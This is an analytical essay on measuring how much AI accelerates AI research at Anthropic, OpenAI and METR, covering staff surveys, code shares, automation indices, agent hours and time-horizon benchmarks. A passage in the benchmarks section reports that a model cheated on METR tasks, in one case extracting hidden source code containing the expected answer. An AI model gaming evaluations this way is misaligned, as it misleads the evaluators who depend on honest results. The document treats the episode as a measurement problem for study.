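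Anthropic asked only 16 people how much Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, multiplied their productivity. The median answer was 2x, and the answers ranged from 1.3x to 8x.

The best-known figure comes from a March 2026 Slack poll of 130 employees in Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, a model then unavailable to the public, as without any AI. Anthropic says the estimate concerned the kinds of projects respondents would have been working on anyway. That wording should exclude Cadillac tasks, provided respondents followed it. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

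*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts the figure more strongly. Its rough guess is that without AI, all technical staff would have to do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, 1.55 times as fast for the company to be as well off as it is with AI. It also suggests that Anthropic employees who have thought about the subject in detail would answer closer to 1.5 than to 4.

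Redwood treats the difference as very important for forecasting. A true fourfold gain would shorten the post's median forecast for an "automated coder" from four years to about 1.3. (An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding.)

The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave a much smaller estimate than his staff. In a podcast interview in February 2026, before the Mythos poll, he put the total speedup from coding models at 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. He may have meant the whole company's progress rather than each person's output, in which case both estimates could be right.

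### From four times the output to less than twice the progress

In the system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's tests and risks, Anthropic takes the fourfold figure seriously but concludes that it implies an overall progress multiplier below 2. One reason is that promising ideas still need large experiments. Anthropic combined the survey result with its estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, and calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain it observed.

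The card doesn't give the number behind this conversion. Redwood Research finds the 40-fold requirement implausible if productivity means the speed of all work. Its own calculation uses the labour exponent of 0.55 from Greenblatt's formula to get software progress, then assumes that software accounts for two thirds of AI progress:

4^0.55 ≈ 2.15, and (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

The exponent is uncertain, and Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how much the result depends on it. The third row uses the compute assumptions from the earlier conversions of trial results, which amount to an exponent of 0.32, and assumes that software accounts for half of overall progress.

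| Assumptions | Overall speedup from fourfold labour | Labour gain needed to double overall progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redwood's central values | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| Redwood's values with an exponent of 0.3 | 1.34 | 21 |
| Exponent of 0.32, software's share one half | 1.28 | 31 |
| Anthropic's estimate | Below 2 | About 40 |

Slightly weaker returns to labour and a smaller share for software are enough to explain Anthropic's high requirement. If Anthropic used a simple power law, its 40-fold requirement would imply an overall speedup of about 1.3 from a fourfold increase in labour.

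The system card also gives a reason to distrust enthusiastic early reports. In the first weeks of internal use, employees claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

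### METR's review of the Risk Report

Anthropic had relied on a staff survey for a more serious decision in its February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so those tests could no longer show that it lacked the necessary abilities. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic therefore judged the model's abilities mainly by the survey of 16 employees.

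In its original review, METR (2026) argued that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, along with other evidence that might give an earlier warning.

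METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before it could fully automate that research. A survey that asks whether a model can replace a researcher could miss this, because all 16 people could correctly answer "no" even if each were working several times faster.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had considered only the report's evidence. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

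METR published no separate reply from Anthropic, but it expected the company to revise the public report in line with the updated review. The Mythos Preview system card does address acceleration without full automation. Anthropic considers such acceleration unlikely by default, because so much talent and compute already go into improving models. It thinks a dramatic acceleration would require AI that could replace at least many senior researchers, or extreme abilities in a few core areas, which staff would notice.

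This dispute is partly about the conversion in the previous table. If Redwood's central values are right, doubling overall progress requires a 5.3-fold gain in labour, whereas Anthropic's estimate implies a 40-fold gain. Under Amdahl's law, even if AI did its share of the work instantly, it would have to do at least 81% of the original work to produce the 5.3-fold gain and at least 97.5% to produce the 40-fold gain.

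### How much to correct the answers

In METR's first trial, developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. Every survey could be corrected for this error in several ways, but they give very different results when the claimed speedup is larger.

| Correction | Claim of 1.4 | Claim of 2 | Claim of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divide by the ratio of believed to measured speedup (1.49) | 0.94 | 1.34 | 2.69 |
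| Subtract the difference between the two speedups (0.41) | 0.99 | 1.59 | 3.59 |
| Add 39 percentage points to the time taken with AI | 0.91 | 1.12 | 1.56 |

One trial can't settle which row is right. It is the only study METR knows of that compared self-reports with an experiment on the same people and the same measure, but it was small and measured time instead of value. Surveys generally report larger gains than experiments, but most of the relevant surveys are also more recent, so they cover better AI. The more recent METR trial probably underestimated the speedup, because keen AI users avoided it.

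The evidence justifies using the value answers of 1.4 to 2 in forecasts instead of the speed answer of 3, and medians instead of averages, which a few extreme claims can pull up. It also justifies treating these medians as more likely too high than too low, but no fixed discount has similar support. Under the same compute assumptions as before, gains of 1.4 to 2 imply a progress multiplier of 1.11 to 1.25.

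For Anthropic's staff, the fourfold claim implies a multiplier of 1.56, and Redwood's guess of 1.55 times implies 1.15. Kwa infers from the company's code output that its researchers became more than twice as productive, which would put the multiplier above 1.25. He assumes the additional code is as good and concise as the old code. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about the value of other employees' work, since they may judge it more accurately than the employees do. Redwood would rather hear from staff who understand exactly what each measure means, even if they are not a representative sample. Both suggestions could reduce confusion about the question, though managers who have spent heavily on AI may be inclined to see a gain.

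### Whether the trend is still informative

Biased answers can still show a trend if the bias stays the same. METR asked one of its value questions for three dates. The median answers were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027, which was a forecast. If people always overstate the gain by the same factor, that factor cancels out, and the true gain grew 1.54-fold between the first two dates. The progress multiplier would then have risen by about 15%, whatever its starting level.

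METR's trials offer a rough check. For the developers who took part in both, the measured speedup rose from 0.84 to 1.22, a 1.45-fold increase. The similarity to the rise that survey respondents reported may be luck, given the wide confidence intervals and the selective choice of tasks in the second trial. But it suggests that respondents were right that the speedup had grown, even if they overestimated its size.

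But the bias may grow as AI improves. Suppose AI makes METR's engineer twice as fast at pull requests at first, and five times as fast later. The value of the engineer's work rises from 1.41 to 2.24 times its level without AI, a 1.58-fold increase. If the engineer instead estimates how long the new work would take by hand, the accurate answers are 1.5 at first and 3 later, a doubling that overstates the growth in value.

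Anthropic's results are even harder to read as a trend. The reported gain rose from about 1.5 in 2025 to 2 for Opus 4.6 and 4 for Mythos Preview, but the company changed both the questions and the group of people it asked. Asking the same people again removes one of these problems. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers twice, six months apart, and could match the answers of 95 of them. METR also wants to question its participants again, which would let it compare their forecast of 2.5 for March 2027 with what they report then. A match would show that their answers are consistent, but both could be wrong by the same factor.

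## AI companies' records of their own automation

Survey answers depend on what people remember and on what they imagine their month would have been like without AI. AI companies also keep automatic records, such as which lines of code came from AI and how long their agents ran. In 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published some totals from these records. The totals don't rely on guesses about working without AI, so they measure how much AI did but not how much slower research would have gone without it.

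### Shares of code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. The figure covers lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It is conservative because the attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and some of the lines not attributed to Claude come from other software rather than people. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. That broader count may be more relevant to research, since a researcher may write a script for one experiment and never merge it.

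Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code. Shares of new code and shares of merged code are measured against different totals, so comparing them doesn't show which company has automated more of its programming.

Anthropic also counts the lines of code that each engineer merges per day. This number stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times its 2024 level. The report's introduction instead gives the eightfold gain relative to 2021–2025, a slightly different baseline because output was already rising in 2025. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality.

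The 80% share and the eightfold gain suggest that Claude mostly added code instead of replacing what people used to write. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now. If Claude writes 80% of them, 160 lines a day still come from other sources, which is more than the engineer's whole output in 2024. If Claude's true share is 90%, other sources still supply 80 lines. This is only a rough check, because the 80% covers the whole company and the eightfold gain describes a typical engineer. But it means that most of today's code has no counterpart in the work of 2024, and the line count doesn't measure what that extra code was worth.

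### One code share, three multipliers

Three invented laboratories show how little the code share reveals about the progress multiplier. In each of them, AI writes 80% of the code.

- **AI adds extra tools.** Researchers write the same 100 lines a day by hand as before. AI adds 400 lines of tests and dashboards, which make the researchers 5% more productive.
- **AI writes the experiment code.** People still design the experiments and interpret the results. Coding and debugging, which used to take 45% of the week, go four times faster.
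- **AI does most of the research.** Researchers get ten times as much done. AI also picks the best of every three possible experiments, which in the earlier example raised progress per experiment by 50%. People write the remaining fifth of the code because they want to control the most sensitive parts themselves.

| Laboratory | AI's share of code | Labour multiplier | Progress multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
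| AI adds extra tools | 80% | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| AI writes the experiment code | 80% | 1.51 | 1.14 |
| AI does most of the research | 80% | 10 | 3.1 |

The last column uses the same compute assumptions as the earlier conversions. A laboratory could move from the top row to the bottom one without changing its code share. It could also have a multiplier below 1 with a code share of 80%, if checking the AI's code took longer than writing it by hand.

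Anthropic's own judgement in August 2026 falls within this range. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its Risk Report that Claude writes a "large majority" of merged code and makes research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduces a broader measure called the R&D Automation Index. Anthropic builds it roughly as follows:

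1. It treats AI research and development as a set of different tasks, of which coding is only one part.
2. It looks for evidence of how staff and Claude did the work in internal records, including messages on Slack.
3. Its own models rate the work on Epoch AI's scale of automation levels, from AL0 to AL5.
4. It adds up the share of work at each level.

The definitions below come from Raj's *AI is now building AI* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The shares for AL3 and for the lowest levels follow from Anthropic's published totals.

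| Level | Who does the work | Share in August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL0 to AL2 | People work without AI (AL0), or AI has a smaller role than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | 64–74% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys the solution with no person involved | 0% |

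In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work.

The 26% figure depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose a team does eight repairs that would take an hour each by hand and two studies that would take 16 hours each. If Claude leads all the repairs and neither study, it leads 80% of the tasks but only 20% of the hours. Weighting the tasks by their value to the next model might give a third figure. The mix of tasks can also shift towards work that AI makes easier, as with the dashboards in METR's example. Claude would then lead a larger share even if people did all the old work as before.

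The ratings are another weak point, because written records probably leave out some of what people do. A researcher who corrects a mistake in Claude's analysis may never mention it on Slack, so a model reading the messages would give Claude too much credit. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If the ratings were equally inflated in both months, this would affect the level more than the trend. Inflated ratings alone are also unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

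Even with perfect ratings, the index would not measure the multiplier, because the levels describe who directs the work, not how much time it takes. The next table shows a range of task speedups, assuming that the shares are percentages of the hours the work would take without AI. Those shares are 26% at AL4, 64% at AL3 and 10% with no speedup.

| Speedup at AL4 | Speedup at AL3 | Labour multiplier | Progress multiplier |
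| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.24 | 1.29 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.66 | 1.52 |

The labour multiplier depends more on the speedup at AL3 than on the speedup for the work that Claude leads, the 26% in the headlines. In the top row, the multiplier would rise from 1.39 to only 1.58 if the work that Claude leads took no time, but to 1.97 if the speedup at AL3 rose from 1.2 to 2. Anthropic could therefore make the index much more informative by publishing time savings for each level.

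Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolates the trend and projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with the research plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor).

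The projection for AL4, where a person still supervises, depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Adding 25 percentage points every six months gives 51% in February 2027 and about 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve that starts at 1% in February 2026 and passes through 26% in August would reach 92% in February 2027. Anthropic found no work at AL5, so there is no trend to extend for that level.

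### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the measurements behind the company's claim to have an automated research intern. Such an intern does well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled person days, but people still choose the research directions and make the final decisions about models.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. But a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person 4–8 hours, so the success rate for that group was more than twice the rate at which agents finished tasks without help.

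An intervention need not take much time. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a six-hour task, spends 20 minutes briefing it and 40 checking its work, and steps in twice for 15 minutes each. The task takes 90 minutes of the researcher's time, a speedup of 4. The agent would be much less useful if the researcher had to watch it constantly to know when to step in. A count of interventions doesn't distinguish these cases, but a record of the minutes the researcher spent would.

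In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technologist and author Ramez Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's chart. He reads the chart as showing that the length of task agents could reliably complete without help stayed near 15 minutes. If so, the agents improved but did not become reliable on longer tasks.

Naam's reading and OpenAI's are compatible. Suppose "reliably" means an 80% chance of success without help, and consider these invented rates:

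| Length of task | Unaided success, January | Unaided success, July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 65% |
| 6 hours | 20% | 40% |

Success rates have risen in every row, but the longest tasks that agents complete reliably are still 15-minute ones. The improvement on longer tasks still saves time. By the delegation rule from the section on company records, a six-hour task with an hour of briefing and checking takes an average of 348 minutes at a 20% success rate and 276 minutes at 40%. The task speedup therefore rises from 1.03 to 1.30, although a researcher still has to check the agent's work.

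Reliability matters more when agents work through long chains of steps. If each of four steps succeeds 80% of the time, all four succeed only 41% of the time, unless something catches the errors in between. Naam's reading is therefore stronger evidence that agents can't do research unsupervised than that they can't usefully speed up supervised research.

Anthropic reports a higher success rate for its own agents, counting a session as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to a cluster where tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. Claude found the faulty setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days.

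The two companies' rates aren't comparable because Anthropic's "open-ended" category describes how vague a request is, while OpenAI groups tasks by length. Claude also judged Claude's sessions, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the rates for a while. A rate can even fall when agents improve, if staff start giving them harder problems.

### Agent hours and the chips behind them

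By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

If an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's, the organisation would have 4.1 times its human labour, and the progress multiplier would be 1.57. If it were worth a tenth as much, the organisation would have 1.31 times its human labour, and the multiplier would be 1.09. An agent's hour might be worth more than a person's when the agent is writing code quickly, and almost nothing when it is waiting for a training run, as the agents in *VibeTraining-Bench* did for much of the time. The calculation also ignores the hours people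 spend directing the agents. Anthropic's count of around 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform is hard to convert into human labour for the same reasons.

OpenAI's post also sorts the agents' output by six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total. AI could influence plans more than that fraction suggests, because a good decision can take very few words.

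The post also describes signs of saved time that wouldn't show up in a count of code. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of posts in one of the main internal help channels also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people.

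In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The company's computing power also grew significantly over the period. Had it stayed the same, experiments per experimenter would be a closer measure of research progress than lines of code. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these figures have.

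Running agents also takes chips. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation, which includes managers and infrastructure staff, used more than $600 of inference (running trained models) a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 a day. In July, OpenAI said the share of its research compute spent on internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

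The 100-fold increase is consistent with either a small or a large final share. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. At this rate, the share doubles about every 27 days. Agents using 5% of research compute would be using all of it in less than four months, so the trend has to slow down soon.

The amount of compute that coding agents use matters because the multiplier compares progress with and without AI at the same total compute. A company without AI could use the agents' chips for experiments. Under the usual assumptions, moving 10% of research compute from experiments to coding agents would by itself slow software progress by about 5%, and researchers would have to become 17% more productive to make up for it. If half of the compute went to agents, they would have to become 2.8 times as productive.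 A rapid rise in inference therefore shows that a company expects a lot from its agents, but it also uses compute that could have gone to experiments, and the gains from the agents have to make up for that loss.

OpenAI's experience with its Astra model suggests that the chips have other uses. In August, after the company restricted work on Astra for security reasons, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers used more computing power on other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

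OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that companies instead publish a measure of results, perplexity, which would avoid counting agents' activity as progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, its logarithm fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. But perplexity also improves with more training compute, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from AI help.

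### METR's access to Anthropic's records

Outsiders usually see only the totals that a company chooses to publish. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and it published its conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary that thezvi quotes, the evidence included:

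- past gains in algorithmic efficiency and in the use of compute
- headcount, and which members of staff had produced which advances
- lines of code and pull requests, for the whole company and for some research teams
- spending on AI agents over time
- internal documents about research that AI had contributed on its own
- about 15 interviews with key staff.

Company data such as headcounts and records of who produced each advance are much more useful for estimating the multiplier than the share of code written by AI. Headcounts can show whether a company sped up because it hired more people, and records of who produced each advance can show whether AI helped with the important ones.

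METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

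Most of the help came from AI assisting people, and few contributions were fully autonomous. This is consistent with an index that puts most work at AL3 and none at AL5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR gave little weight to staff polls in which people claimed to be about 12 times as productive.

Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not settle how large AI's contribution is.

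METR changed its view of Anthropic's August Risk Report after reading it alongside a private version and other internal data. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is a reason not to assume that AI companies' public figures always exaggerate their progress, even though the companies have commercial reasons to impress investors.

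ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions. He says AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", and promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

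## Benchmarks: from task length to the share of work AI can take over

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, whereas AI companies measure their agents' success on the work their staff hand over, and that mix of tasks changes from month to month. Forecasters of AI research rely most on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

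A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to mean that a model can work alone for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Converting a horizon into the share of research time that can be delegated to AI requires several assumptions.

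### How METR computes a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's suite had 228 tasks by January 2026. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster on graphics chips.

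METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length. Each model then tries each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, it fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time and p is the model's chance of success. The fit finds h, which is the 50% horizon, and β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from four hours to eight. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives

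80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

In March 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so β is about 0.6. On that curve, the model succeeds on 82% of one-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 46% of 16-hour tasks.

### Horizons and doubling times

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
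| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The first four rows come from METR (2026), published in January before METR corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

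Estimates of how fast horizons grow depend on the year the trend starts. In METR's January data, the 50% horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by 3.6, 7 and 17.

Changing the tasks also changes the trend. On the original suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new suite lowered the estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 by 35% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper.

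Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in this easier range, but the growth since then was not.

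### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. Only five of its 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder points out, and none is over 30 hours. Beyond that range, the estimate depends on a curve that METR fitted mostly to shorter tasks.

METR used Opus 4.6 to demonstrate the problem. It replaced the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new results were strictly better. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

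The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. By its own analysis, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Because of these errors, the tasks with the longest estimates are probably shorter than estimated, and one rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes.

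Cheating made the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even less certain. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
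| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure may be too low, since the model might have been able to solve honestly a task it cheated on, but the 270-hour figure gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

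In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

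### How the chance of failure changes during a task

A 50% horizon alone doesn't show how often a model succeeds at other lengths. Toby Ord proposed a simple answer, in which an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate, and it is how radioactive atoms decay. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on half of 12-hour tasks, a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks. The 80% horizon would always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon:

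ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32

METR's measured ratios of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon are well below 0.32. For Opus 4.6, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 3 hours 51 minutes, but the fitted curve gives about 70 minutes, a ratio of 0.10. Kwa and colleagues found that earlier AI models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. The odd failures on easy tasks explain part of the difference for Opus 4.6. When METR removed them, the 80% horizon rose to just over two hours and the ratio to about 0.25, still below the predicted 0.32.

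Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall as a task goes on:

p = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ sets how long tasks can be before the agent usually fails. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls with time if κ is below 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

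This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to abandon the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He was still puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A κ closer to the human value would have explained this, but Hamilton's estimate for the model was similar to those for other AI agents.

The Weibull and METR's logistic curve fit about equally well, each doing better for seven of the models Hamilton compared. They disagree at the extremes, as these calculated success rates for a 12-hour horizon show:

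| Length of task | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 99% | 93% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 86% | 82% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 70% | 66% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 24% | 33% |
| 160 hours | 0.01% | 4% | 17% |

For a month-long project, the predicted success rate is either almost zero or about one in six, depending on the curve, and METR has no tasks of that length to show which curve is right. Predictions at high reliability are just as uncertain. Ord calculates that the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve is one-twentieth of the one from METR's curve.

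The measured hazard could fall because some tasks suit AI better than others, even if an agent gets no more reliable as it works. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but half of all tasks have a 50% horizon of 1 hour and the other half have one of 16 hours. The combined data would still show a falling hazard, with a 50% horizon of about 3 hours and an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22.

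If an AI fails at random, a researcher has to brief it and check its work on every task, including those it will fail. If it reliably fails at certain kinds of task, the researcher can learn not to delegate those tasks and save the time it would take to brief the AI and check its work on them.

### From a horizon to hours saved

The conversion to a delegable share has four steps:

1. Divide the researcher's hours by the length of the task they belong to.
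2. Read the success rate at each length from the fitted curve.
3. Apply the delegation rule from the section on company records, by which handing over a task pays only if the success rate exceeds briefing and checking time as a fraction of the task's length.
4. Shorten the horizon to allow for the difference between benchmark tasks and real work.

Nobody has published the distribution for step 1, so the one below is invented. It leaves out ten hours of the 40-hour week, which go to choosing questions, reading, writing and meetings. Briefing and checking are assumed to take ten minutes plus a fifth of the task's length.

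| Length of task | Hours in the week | Success rate needed | Success, 12-hour horizon | Success, 2.4-hour horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 87% | 91% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 8 | 37% | 82% | 63% |
| 4 hours | 10 | 24% | 66% | 42% |
| 16 hours | 6 | 21% | 46% | 24% |
| 80 hours | 2 | 20% | 24% | 11% |

The last column contains the discount. Kwa and colleagues tested people and AI agents on a small set of METR's own code changes. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times. A researcher at an AI company is like a maintainer, so an hour of their work may correspond to five hours or more in METR's suite. Dividing 12 hours by 5 gives 2.4 hours, and by 18 gives 40 minutes.

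| Horizon in the researcher's own time | Delegable share | Hours saved per week | Labour multiplier | Progress multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours | 75% | 9.5 | 1.31 | 1.09 |
| 2.4 hours | 60% | 4.1 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| 40 minutes | 45% | 0.7 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

The progress multipliers use the same compute assumptions as earlier sections. Between the first row and the last, the delegable share falls by less than half, but the hours saved fall by more than 90%. The share counts every task worth handing over, even if doing so saves only a few minutes. A company that reports its delegable share should therefore also report the hours saved.

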